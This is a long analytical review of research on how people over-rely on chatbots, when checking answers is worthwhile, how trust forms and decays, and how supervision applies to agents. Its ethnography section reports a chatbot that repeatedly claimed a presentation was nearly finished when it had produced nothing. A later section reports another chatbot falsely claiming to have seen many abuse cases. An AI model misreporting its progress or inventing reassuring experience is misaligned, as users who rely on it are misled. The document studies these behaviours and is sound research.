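Someone who checks fewer of a chatbot's answers may only be saving time. The argument's third premise is that the skipped checks would have caught errors that matter, so which checks people skip is more important than how many they skip.

### A rule for when to check

A check is worth making when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs its cost:

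p × d × h > c

Here p is the probability that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check reveals the error in time, h is the harm avoided by catching it, and c is the burden of checking, which is mostly time.

Suppose a cook spends three minutes checking a chatbot's suggested oven temperature against a cookbook, and a parent spends one minute checking its suggested paracetamol dose against the label on the bottle. Both value their time at 20p a minute. *Between the Commits* (2026) found errors in about 6% of the checkable facts that AI coding assistants stated during long programming sessions, and this example uses that as its starting error rate. The rates for cooking and medicine may be very different, and the other numbers are illustrative.

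| | Oven temperature | Paracetamol dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the check catches an error (d) | 80% | 90% |
| Harm avoided (h) | £15 for a ruined dinner | £500 for a wrong dose |
| Cost of checking (c) | 60p | 20p |
| Benefit if 6% of answers are wrong | 72p | £27 |
| Benefit if 1% are wrong | 12p | £4.50 |
| Benefit if 0.1% are wrong | about 1p | 45p |

The £500 is an average, because many wrong doses do no lasting harm and a few do a great deal. The break-even error rate is c ÷ (d × h), which is 5% for the oven temperature and about 1 in 2,250 for the dose. Both checks are therefore worthwhile at an error rate of 6%, but at 1% only the parent should still check. As models improve, it can become sensible to stop checking oven temperatures in the cookbook long before it is sensible to stop checking doses on the label.

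Better models can also make a second check unnecessary. On the first night of fever, the parent read the leaflet and then rang a pharmacist. Suppose the call takes ten minutes, costs £2, and catches 90% of the errors that reading missed. If 6% of the chatbot's answers are wrong, 0.6% are still wrong after the parent reads the leaflet, and the call is worth £2.70. If only 1% are wrong, the call is worth 45p, which is less than it costs. A parent who stops ringing the pharmacist as chatbots improve may therefore be making a good decision, even though a survey would record less checking.

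However, the relevant error rate includes more than the model's own errors. Suppose that once in 200 times the chatbot bases its answer on a weaker syrup than the one in the bottle. Unless it prompts the user for the syrup's strength, the error rate then stays at 0.5% or more however good the model's arithmetic becomes, and reading the label is worth at least £2.25.

Checking can also do harm by leading someone to abandon a right answer. If a chatbot is wrong 1% of the time, and a check leads people to drop 1% of its correct answers, the check introduces about as many errors as it removes. In the experiment where Yazan and colleagues tracked people's browsing, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer even when it was right. Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not predict better accuracy. The researchers had deliberately chosen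 questions on which online sources conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the most common misleading ones in the search results. A search will work better on an easier question, but a parent who finds that a medicine's label and the chatbot disagree should still call the pharmacist before choosing between them.

Whether it is reasonable to use an answer unchecked depends on what the user could know beforehand. A cook who follows a chatbot's recipe without checking a cookbook may have chosen reasonably, even if the cake burns. But a parent who takes a medicine dose from a chatbot without reading the label has relied on it too much, even if the dose is right. Experimenters can rarely apply this standard, so they usually count any acceptance of a wrong answer as overreliance. That is easier to measure, but it treats some reasonable decisions as mistakes.

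### Automation complacency and automation bias

Psychologists studied overreliance in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. Parasuraman and Riley called it misuse of automation and said it could lead people to fail to monitor the automation and to make biased decisions.

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less well, typically when it has been reliable and the person has other things to do. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They had to step in whenever the system missed a fault. They caught far fewer of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. They did well when monitoring the gauges was their only task.

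*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research that followed and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Both experts and beginners showed it, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

Automation bias means relying on a decision aid's advice instead of looking at the evidence. A pilot makes an error of commission by following an automated recommendation to shut down a healthy engine even though the gauges look normal. Overlooking a failing engine because no alarm sounded is an error of omission.

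Someone watching gauges has to stay alert through hours in which nothing happens, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question is usually waiting for the answer and reads it when it arrives. The volunteers also had the evidence in view, while a parent has to fetch the bottle from the cupboard to check the answer. The parent's lapse is therefore less likely to come from wandering attention than from a decision, perhaps barely considered, that the trip isn't worth it.

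Automation bias is the closer parallel, because a chatbot gives advice that the user can accept or reject. Complacency still applies when something competes for the user's attention, such as a child crying at three in the morning.

### Experiments with wrong answers

People may act on a chatbot's wrong answer because they accept its answers out of habit, because they consider this one and judge it right, or because they have no way to tell it is wrong. Only habit directly supports the claim that routine use is to blame. An experiment that records how often people accept wrong answers does not by itself show which reason applied.

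Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example of such a puzzle, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but many people quickly answer 10p. Some participants could consult an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

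In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory. Those without the assistant solved 45.8%. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when it then gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about four times in five. The assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

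Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps control of the reasoning, as when an accountant uses a calculator. Of all the cases across their three experiments in which someone consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer from it, they classified 73.2% as surrender.

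That figure probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. Shaw and Nave counted every case in which a person followed the assistant's wrong answer, but these were the wrong answers that people tend to reach on their own. Someone who had already decided that the ball cost 10p when the assistant gave the same answer would count as having surrendered. Others may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. The assistant clearly did change some answers, because people did worse when it was wrong than when they had no assistant. But the experiment recorded people's answers, so how carefully they checked what the assistant told them has to be inferred.

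Following the assistant was also reasonable at first, since people had no reason to expect sabotage. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants could discover that the assistant made mistakes, because they learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They also earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the other group. So people can become more careful within minutes if they are told whether their answers are right, but even these participants accepted most of the wrong answers.

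Money and feedback also helped people when they had no assistant. On a single puzzle done without one, 64.2% of the motivated group were right, compared with 42.4% of the others. On puzzles where the assistant was wrong, the figures were 45.5% and 30.7%. Compared with having no assistant, a wrong one therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points in the motivated group and about 12 in the other. Motivation made people better at the puzzles but did not reduce the harm from a wrong answer.

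Another paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), reports five experiments with 3,132 participants on whether having an assistant makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. More advanced models often got most of them right, so the results describe how people respond to bad advice, not how often current chatbots give it.

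In the first experiment, people without the assistant declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without the assistant got 27.5% of the questions right and those with it got 9.2%. The assistant must therefore have led some people to abandon answers they would have got right, as well as supplying answers where they had none. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access to the assistant raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

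Participants had little reason to decline a question when a wrong guess carried no penalty, so in three of the experiments some of them earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In the experiment where people were reminded of the stakes before every question, those with the assistant consulted it less often, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. They also declined more questions, but still only 8%, compared with 41% among people with the same stakes and no assistant. When the assistant's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results, people declined just as rarely.

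When gains and losses are equal, answering is a good bet if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. People who had both the assistant and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering made sense by their own estimate, but they were wrong to be so confident. Few participants can have been calculating the odds, though, because those without the assistant reported an average confidence of only 37.7 and still answered about four questions in five.

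Marcoccia and colleagues used a different kind of question and got results consistent with Shaw and Nave's, although they did not replicate the experiments exactly. Both teams mainly measured one-off judgements. Neither measured how often people check answers, since Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked elsewhere.

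Yazan and colleagues let people check other sources, and many still accepted wrong answers. They describe an earlier experiment on medical questions that had a similar result. People who searched the web agreed less blindly with an AI and were more accurate, but overall accuracy was still lower with the AI than without it. Yazan and colleagues also compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high for the warm version, after adjusting for other factors such as trust. They detected no difference between the two versions in whether people ended up with the correct answer, so the practical effect of the warm manner is uncertain.

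### When an assistant contradicts experts

Each of those experiments had a right answer, but many everyday questions don't, such as whether to follow a surveyor's advice to replace a roof this year. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested how far an assistant could turn people against expert advice on a question like this.

The final sample was 407 people in the United Kingdom. They read about an invented city, Harborview, that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. After the conversation, participants decided on the budget again.

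All participants got the same counterarguments, but the assistant's style varied. Some got a warm style, with praise and emojis. Some got a contextualized style, which used analogies from the person's job, studies or hobbies to explain its points. Some got both, and others got neither.

The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only contextualization weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. An assistant with both reduced confidence about as much as the plain one. The researchers suggest that the plain version may have seemed more competent, though they did not test this.

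Style made no detectable difference to people's decisions. In every version, 54% to 60% of the people who first approved the budget later rejected it. Only 9.5% of those who first rejected it changed their minds in the experts' favour.

The researchers measured both trust in the assistant's competence and a more emotional kind of trust, but only trust in its competence predicted whether people followed it. People who rated themselves more familiar with AI terms also relied on the assistant more, even though they thought it less competent. They may have overestimated their ability to judge its arguments, or they may have found the arguments good without thinking highly of the assistant. Familiarity with AI terms is a weak measure of the ability to tell when an assistant is wrong.

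This experiment cannot show overreliance, because neither side was right. It also does not show that people prefer an AI's judgement to an expert's, because the assistant spoke last and could answer questions, while the experts had only a written assessment and could not reply. A human critic with the same arguments might have changed just as many minds, but the experiment did not include one. It measured a single judgement about an imaginary city, made by people who had no stake in the outcome.

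### Whether users can tell that an answer is wrong

Whether a user catches an error when checking an answer depends partly on what they know. Most of the ChatGPT users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally tell when it was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. One said they sometimes recognized a wrong answer because "that was a weird way to say it". But odd phrasing is a poor guide when a model's errors are as fluent as its correct answers.

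Yazan and colleagues' browsing experiment gives some reason to doubt users' confidence in their own knowledge. When the chatbot was wrong, people who said they were familiar with a topic agreed with it more often and were less accurate. The questions were designed to mislead. For example, someone who vaguely remembers hearing that elephants recognise themselves in mirrors may feel sure that they were the first animals other than primates to do so, when the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins. The engineering student who noticed that ChatGPT had left out a liquid's density had real expertise, which is different from a feeling of familiarity. Participants who said they knew more about chatbots, however, were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

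In a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, 319 people who used generative AI at work described 936 tasks they had done with it. They reported less critical thinking when they were more confident that the AI could do a task, and more when they were more confident in their own ability to do it. This fits the idea that people examine an answer more closely when they feel able to judge it. Some respondents said they knew too little about a subject to improve on the AI's answer.

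The survey is weaker evidence about habit. Participants described their own thinking and took part only once, and the survey asked about critical thinking, which covers much more than verification. Easy tasks could also explain part of the pattern, since someone who asks an AI to write a meeting invitation has good reason both to trust it and to think very little.

Routine use could also reduce people's ability to check answers. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and how much of the material they retained. It interprets this as cognitive surrender across a whole population. But students who copy correct answers also learn less, so poor retention does not show that anyone accepted an error. Poor retention still matters for oversight because a student who never learned to estimate an answer is less likely to notice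 when a chatbot misplaces a decimal point, even if they check just as often.

### Reliance in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a broader kind of overreliance in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. An automated tool rated each conversation's potential to have these effects.

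Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could badly distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health.

In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner. Claude supplied complete messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them, and the users appeared to adopt them with little or no change. These conversations could run to more than 100 exchanges. Some people later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, and one wrote, "it wasn't me".

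The rule for when to check still applies to such messages, but verification doesn't help much because no reference lists the right thing to write to a girlfriend. It is more useful for the sender to ask whether the message is true to what they feel, though a well-written draft makes that question easy to skip. Using borrowed words is not always a mistake. A man who asks for help with a birthday message and is happy to sign it has lost nothing, and Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to someone else need not be disempowering.

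Asking for the next line a hundred times looks more like habit than anything people did in the laboratory experiments. But the researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a person from one week to the next. They also mainly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what the user did afterwards.

In conversations on which users had submitted feedback, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This does not show that individuals became more dependent, because the models, the people who sent feedback, and what people used the models for may all have changed. Users gave the conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. If people enjoy the conversations in which they leave the most judgement to the assistant, they will not be able to tell from their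 own satisfaction that they are relying on it too much.

### What a laboratory session can show about a year of use

Experimenters can plant an error, decide at random who sees it and compare the results. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that a wrong answer from an assistant can leave people worse off than no answer, and that money and quick feedback make people more careful. Researchers couldn't learn this from chat logs, because they often don't know which answers in the logs were wrong.

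The experiments are a poor guide to how often this happens at home. Their assistants were wrong half the time or nearly always, while a household chatbot is wrong much less often. Research on complacency suggests that people are worse at catching rare failures in a system that has been consistently reliable, so the experiments could understate the problem. But participants also had little at stake, which could make the experiments overstate it. A parent has far more reason to check an answer about a child's medicine than a volunteer has to check one about a cartoon turtle, and can also call a pharmacist.

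A half-hour session cannot show how a year of use changes people. Participants arrive with habits and expectations they formed elsewhere, and the experimenter sees only the result. Shaw and Nave list this among the limits of their work, and ask whether trust in an assistant grows or fades with experience and how people learn to detect its errors. Home use also lacks the feedback that helped their participants, because nobody tells a parent after each question whether the answer was right.

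The third premise is probably false for most everyday questions. Someone who no longer checks oven temperatures or spelling loses very little, and will lose less as models improve. The premise is much more plausible for the few questions where an error would do serious harm and checking takes little effort. Even then, one person might go for years without meeting a serious error, but the total across all users could be large. Suppose that 10 million people, about 1% of ChatGPT's users, each skip reading the label for one dose a year, and that one answer in a thousand is wrong. That would be 10,000 wrong doses a year, most of which they would have caught by spending a minute checking the bottle. We cannot tell from the experiments whether a parent who sensibly stops ringing the pharmacist will keep reading the label.

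## Trust: what users trust, and how experience changes it

Whether that parent keeps reading the label may depend on what they have learned from a year of answers. The argument's fourth premise is that experience does not restore the checks people have dropped. An older theory of trust in machines suggests that it does, because users trust a machine less after it fails and then watch it more closely.

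### Calibrated trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on how pilots, drivers and plant operators come to trust machines. In their account, people's reliance on a machine depends partly on trust and partly on the risk, the effort of using the machine, and how confident they are that they could do the job themselves.

Too much trust in automation and too little can both do damage. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

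Calibrated trust matches what the machine can do. Lee and See also assess trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the machine's ability changes. Someone whose trust has poor resolution trusts a chatbot that is right 80% of the time about as much as one that is right 99.9% of the time. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and situations. A parent with highly specific trust would rely on a chatbot for spelling but not for medicine doses, and would trust a dose less if the chatbot had not asked which syrup they had. A person's trust can therefore match a chatbot's average performance and still be badly wrong for questions about medicine.

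### How trust grows and falls

In the 1980s Bonnie Muir proposed that trust in machines develops in stages, as psychologists had suggested it does between romantic partners. People first learn whether they can predict what the machine will do, then come to see it as dependable, and finally have faith in it, meaning they judge that they can rely on it in general. A parent might find that a chatbot always converts cups to grams correctly, begin to depend on it in the kitchen, and end up asking it about a fever. In this model, good performance builds trust and extends it to new tasks, and failure takes it away.

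In later experiments, Muir and Neville Moray found that the stages occurred in reverse order. Operators who had read what the machine was for started with faith in it, and only later judged whether it was dependable and predictable. Lee and See conclude that trust depends on the information people have at the time. Someone opening a chatbot for the first time has no record to judge it by, but has probably heard friends praise it.

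The research on faults fits Muir's model better. Operators' trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually if the fault was temporary. If the fault was permanent, trust kept falling until operators understood it and could work around it. A small, unpredictable fault reduced trust more than a large, constant one. But operators can only react to faults they see. Lee and See note that people may monitor a highly trusted machine less often, so their trust can keep growing even if the machine occasionally fails.

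### Users who stayed after a failure

The ethnography of daily chatbot users by Beacock and colleagues is the main challenge to Muir's model. The researchers, from Google's Jigsaw unit and the consultancy Gemic, worked in New York, Berlin and Singapore. Participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, then had interviews of about two hours, often looking through their chat histories with the researchers. Some did a further interview with a friend or relative, who could bring up habits they had not mentioned. The researchers later interviewed 12 people again.

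A business owner whom the study calls Rhonda asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors on a short deadline. It agreed, and told her several times that the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting, it failed to produce anything, and she had to make the presentation herself. Rhonda had tried to monitor the work by asking the chatbot about its progress. Asking to see the slides would have exposed the problem sooner.

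She kept using chatbots because one missed deadline mattered less to her than what she felt she had gained from them. She said they had helped her recognise the signs of spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, and she felt that AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%.

The medical student who had never trusted his chatbot was just as forgiving about the investment figure it had invented. He demanded to know how it would avoid repeating the mistake, and it replied with a fire emoji. When he told the researchers about it, he laughed it off and said, "It isn't supposed to be reliable."

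Beacock and colleagues found that many participants weighed errors against a feeling that AI made them more capable. Their enthusiasm often surged early and survived serious failures, whereas under Muir's model it would build slowly and fall with each failure. The researchers conclude that people were judging themselves more than the machine, by asking how using it made them feel and whether that feeling was worth the errors. A salesman in the study said that if an error was unlikely and would have little impact, using the answer was "worth the risk". His reasoning resembles the rule for when a check is worth making, but it depends on knowing how often the chatbot is wrong, which he could only estimate from the errors he had noticed.

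These cases count against Muir's stages more than against trust theory as a whole. Lee and See treat trust as only one of the things people weigh, so their account already allows for people who rely on a machine they distrust. The ethnography also has more evidence on whether people kept using chatbots than on how they checked them. Rhonda could have kept using hers and insisted on seeing a draft the next time, but the study does not report whether she did. The student is better evidence for the fourth premise, because he explained why the error had not made him more cautious.

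Because the study recruited daily users, it also left out anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad mistake. It can show that some people keep using chatbots after a failure, but not how common that is.

### Unstable lives and self-doubt

People with unpredictable daily lives tended to use chatbots for more sensitive matters and to feel they benefited more. Angela, an American with several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends. She called her chatbot her nutritionist, her advisor and her "big sister", and said her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". She credited it with reversing her prediabetes and helping her leave her partner. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with close friends and many interests, used AI mainly for administration, lesson planning and proofreading, and did not discuss his feelings with it.

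If this pattern is common, the people who ask a chatbot the most consequential questions may have the fewest others around to notice a bad answer. A friend might tell Nathan that some advice sounds odd, but Angela had asked the chatbot questions she would once have asked a friend.

Self-confidence mattered too. Lila, who had long doubted herself, repeatedly got stuck revising work emails with ChatGPT and then blamed herself for the wasted time. She said she believed that "whatever ChatGPT produces is so much better than what I can do". The salesman, by contrast, switched to another chatbot when ChatGPT got stuck on a task, and the second chatbot solved it at once. According to Lee and See, earlier research on automation similarly found that operators with little confidence in themselves were more inclined to leave a process to the automatic controller.

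Using an assistant may lower people's confidence in their own ability. *Authorship Drift* (2026) followed 302 people as they wrote with a language model. With each turn, their trust in the model rose by an average of 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, and their belief in their own ability fell by about the same amount. But self-belief stayed stable in 57% of participants and clearly declined in 28%. The study covered a single session, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts or builds up over months. If it does, experienced users may become less willing to overrule an answer that looks wrong to them.

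Beacock and colleagues drew the links with stability and confidence from a few dozen interviews with keen users in three large cities, which cannot show what caused what. The gains were also self-reported. The researchers had no independent evidence that Angela's chatbot had improved her health, and they acknowledge that some of the gains people felt may be illusory.

Google funded the study, and Google employees led the design and the writing. The company makes a chatbot, Gemini, so it has an interest in a finding that users feel empowered and forgive errors. But the paper also reports participants' fears of becoming dependent or "getting dumb", and several of its examples are embarrassing for any company that sells a chatbot.

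### The answer, the assistant, the company or oneself

The medical student said he didn't trust his chatbot, but he asked it about investments, so he must have trusted something. People can doubt a particular answer and distrust the company behind the assistant, yet still think well of the assistant and feel sure they could cope with a mistake. A single survey question about trust mixes these attitudes together, which may be one reason Pyae found almost no correlation between trust and checking.

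*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) looked more closely at 24 people who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Most were young and lived in the UK. Over two weeks, they wrote 92 diary entries about their conversations, and 22 participants shared transcripts. All 24 then gave an interview.

Few of them trusted the companies much. Eight thought AI firms were harming society or the environment, and six worried about their personal data. Yet 17 felt safer confiding in a chatbot than in a person, because it would not judge or gossip about them. Some smart speaker owners had made a similar compromise by living with a device they suspected of recording everything.

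Many of them did trust their own judgement. Twenty-one said they controlled the conversation, and most of these said they decided for themselves whether a response was sound. One treated a chatbot's answer as "a really valuable data point" to combine with other evidence. Seventeen had learned to shape the replies. One of them had written detailed instructions for the chatbot and trusted it more because it was following them. But such instructions mostly change how a chatbot answers. Someone who tells it to be blunt will get blunter replies, which may be no more accurate.

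Trust in one's own judgement only helps if that judgement catches errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, some people who said they verified everything also accepted a chatbot's summaries uncritically. In one transcript that Volpato and colleagues collected, a participant had cut off contact with an abusive relative who knew their address, and was afraid of being found. The chatbot assured them that it had seen many people in this situation and that none had been found by their abusers. Nobody could check this claim, and the chatbot had no such cases to draw on. A frightened person might have taken fewer precautions as a result.

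Checking a chatbot's answers can also lead people to trust it enough to stop checking. Eleven participants trusted chatbots more after confirming their answers, for example by looking at the sources or comparing an answer with a doctor's. This added trust is sensible if the answers people check early on are as difficult to get right as the ones they later accept without checking. But a chatbot that matches a doctor's advice on a common complaint may still be wrong about an unusual one.

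Eleven participants described a later period of habit or emotional closeness. One said that after six months, starting a conversation "kind of happens automatically". Volpato and colleagues draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann to separate familiarity from trust. The two can feel alike, but people can become familiar with something without considering whether its benefits outweigh its risks. This distinction matters for the fourth premise because an error may reduce someone's trust in the chatbot without changing their habit of consulting it.

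Knowing how a chatbot works may make people warier than using one does. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) surveyed 115 people, mostly young adults. Those who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT less. Frequent users trusted it more, as in Yazan and colleagues' browsing experiment, and again it is unclear whether the use or the trust came first.

### Trusting a chatbot like a person

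People who see a chatbot as a kind of person may judge it more by its manner than by its record. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) examined how this perception relates to people's social lives. The study randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks, and 155 finished.

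Participants who wanted company or support more on the first day went on to anthropomorphise Replika more, meaning that they attributed humanlike qualities such as consciousness to it (r = .40). Their view of the chatbot therefore depended partly on what they needed before they used it. Those who anthropomorphised it more also said it had done more good to their relationships with family and friends (r = .71 by the final day). But they did not score higher on a separate scale of social health, and the Replika group as a whole did no better on that scale than the group that played word games.

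Three weeks may be too short to change a person's social life, and a general scale could miss small improvements. Still, the mismatch is a reason for caution about the gains Rhonda and Angela described, because people can feel that a chatbot has helped them when a broader measure shows no difference. Trust was not one of the study's main outcomes, so the study cannot show whether seeing a mind in a chatbot makes people check it less. The researchers also did not randomly assign how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so the links with anthropomorphism are only correlations.

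Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for trust in what people wrote to their AI companions. They analysed 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding transcripts that were only role-play. At least three people labelled each transcript for 14 behaviours that they considered relevant to emotional overreliance. At least one of these behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts.

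Of these, 22 showed what the researchers call parasocial trust, meaning users treated the companion's personal advice as credible. The term comes from research on one-sided relationships, such as a viewer's attachment to a television presenter. Thirteen showed deference, in which users let the companion decide an emotional question, such as whether they were overthinking a relationship problem. Deference is a greater concern for oversight because users have handed over the judgement they would otherwise use to catch bad advice.

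Both behaviours were much less common than treating the companion as a real social partner, which appeared in 58 transcripts. Overreliance here means acting on an output that the user should have checked or rejected. The labels cover more than that, since advice that a user finds credible may be good. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of harm linked to the relationship in only about one transcript in ten. But a transcript can miss harm that the user never mentions, and people who donate their chats may differ from those who keep them private.

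### How a good record can mislead

Even someone who judges a chatbot purely by its record can overestimate its accuracy, because they remember only the errors they noticed. Suppose a user asks 1,000 questions a year, 5% of the answers are wrong, and the user notices a fifth of the errors. The user remembers 10 mistakes in 1,000 answers, so the chatbot seems to be right 99% of the time instead of 95%.

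| | Wrong answers | Errors noticed | Errors missed | How often the chatbot seems right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50 | 10 | 40 | 99% |
| The user checks half as much | 50 | 5 | 45 | 99.5% |
| The chatbot becomes twice as accurate | 25 | 5 | 20 | 99.5% |

If a user who used to notice ten mistakes checks half as much and notices only five, the chatbot seems to have improved. The user can't tell this from a real improvement, which could also leave them remembering five mistakes. If they check even less because the chatbot seems better, they will notice fewer errors still, which gives them another reason to check less.

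The mistake is to count every unchecked answer as correct. If the user found those first 10 errors by checking 200 answers chosen at random, the right calculation is 10 divided by 200, which gives the true error rate of 5%. Hardly anyone keeps such a tally, but even a rough sense of how many answers they have checked would stop people from assuming that a year without complaints had no errors.

Thorough checking also proves less than people might expect. Someone could check 300 answers properly and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so an error rate of about 1% is still possible at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, after a run of checks without an error, the highest plausible error rate is 3 divided by the number of checks. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks, or nearly three years at three a day, and the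 company would probably have replaced the model before then.

This calculation also assumes that the checked answers are of the same kind as the one the user is about to rely on. Three hundred good recipes are little evidence that an answer about paracetamol is right. If a parent asked only ten medical questions in a year and all ten answers were right, the error rate on medical questions could still be as high as 26%.

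Under the illustrative figures used earlier, reading the label is worthwhile unless fewer than 1 in 2,250 of the assistant's doses are wrong. A parent would need to check more than 6,700 doses without finding an error to establish from experience that the error rate is that low, and no family will ask that many questions about medicine. A family's own good experience therefore can't justify giving up the label, though other evidence, such as a large independent test, might.

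### When errors teach people where to check

The errors people do notice can still be useful. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, asked eight people to rate their chatbot conversations twice over two weeks. A browser extension requested the first rating soon after the conversation and the second when the person opened an email on a similar subject, on average 44 hours later. Participants rated 71 conversations both times. Their trust changed for 40 of these, falling for 32.

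Some had discovered mistakes in the meantime. An estate agent had emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described to her. She said she had sounded completely certain in the email "because I was sure of the source". She learned of the mistake only because one of those colleagues told her that the policy no longer existed, which she then confirmed elsewhere.

Eight people are too few to generalize from, and the study itself may have caused some of the doubt it measured. One participant said the repeated questions had made them notice how readily the chatbot agreed with them. Participants also kept reporting that they acted on chatbots' recommendations throughout the two weeks, and the researchers did not measure whether lower trust led to more checking. The way a chatbot responds to a mistake may also limit how much trust users lose. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*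 (2026) found that a social chatbot could protect its credibility by correcting its own error, although the experiment covered only one conversation and one correction.

Another participant in the two-week study had learned to trust a chatbot for some parts of travel planning more than others. He used its itinerary to choose sights and hotels, but consulted other services for details such as hotel prices, where he found it less dependable. Lee and See recommend this kind of specific trust. They report similar behaviour among plant operators, who lost trust in a faulty controller but not in others that worked independently, and who could rely on a faulty machine once they knew what was wrong with it.

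Learning of this kind can help users catch more errors with the same number of checks. Suppose that 200 of the user's 1,000 questions concern prices and opening times, and that these account for 40 of the 50 errors. A user who notices a fifth of the errors will remember eight about prices and opening times and two about everything else, which is enough to suggest a pattern. If the user then checks only prices and opening times, those 200 checks could catch all 40 errors, whereas 200 checks spread at random would catch about 10. This user could still look careless in a survey, having stopped checking most subjects.

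As with smart speakers, however, people learn only from the errors they notice. A visitor who arrives at a locked museum knows at once that the chatbot gave the wrong closing time. If it recommends too little paracetamol for a child, the fever may persist, and the parent will probably blame the illness. After a year, that parent may have learned to check opening times but remember no medical errors. They could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the chatbot is good at medicine.

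The fourth premise is therefore too broad. People can learn to check a chatbot's answers when its mistakes are frequent and obvious, although some still don't. When mistakes are rare or leave no visible sign, longer use is more likely to reassure people than to teach them to check. For example, a chatbot may give a wrong dose only rarely, and the error may go unnoticed.

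## Delegation: supervising an assistant that acts

The argument's fifth premise is that the habits people form when using an assistant for answers carry over to when it acts for them. An agent can act before anyone looks, so its user has to decide when to check what it is doing, and a late check may find a mistake that nobody can fix.

### Four ways to supervise a grocery order

Suppose a family hands its weekly shop to an agent. The agent reads the family's past orders, fills a basket, replaces anything out of stock, pays, and messages a neighbour who will take in the delivery. This week the usual cereal has sold out, and the agent picks one that contains almonds, although one of the children has a nut allergy.

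| Step | Can the family undo it? |
|---|---|
| Read past orders and the family calendar | No. They can withdraw access, but the agent already has the information |
| Fill the basket and choose replacements | Yes, by editing the basket |
| Pay | Usually, until the shop's deadline for changes |
| Receive the delivery | Partly. The shop may refund the cereal but not the fresh fish |
| Message the neighbour | No, once the neighbour has read it |

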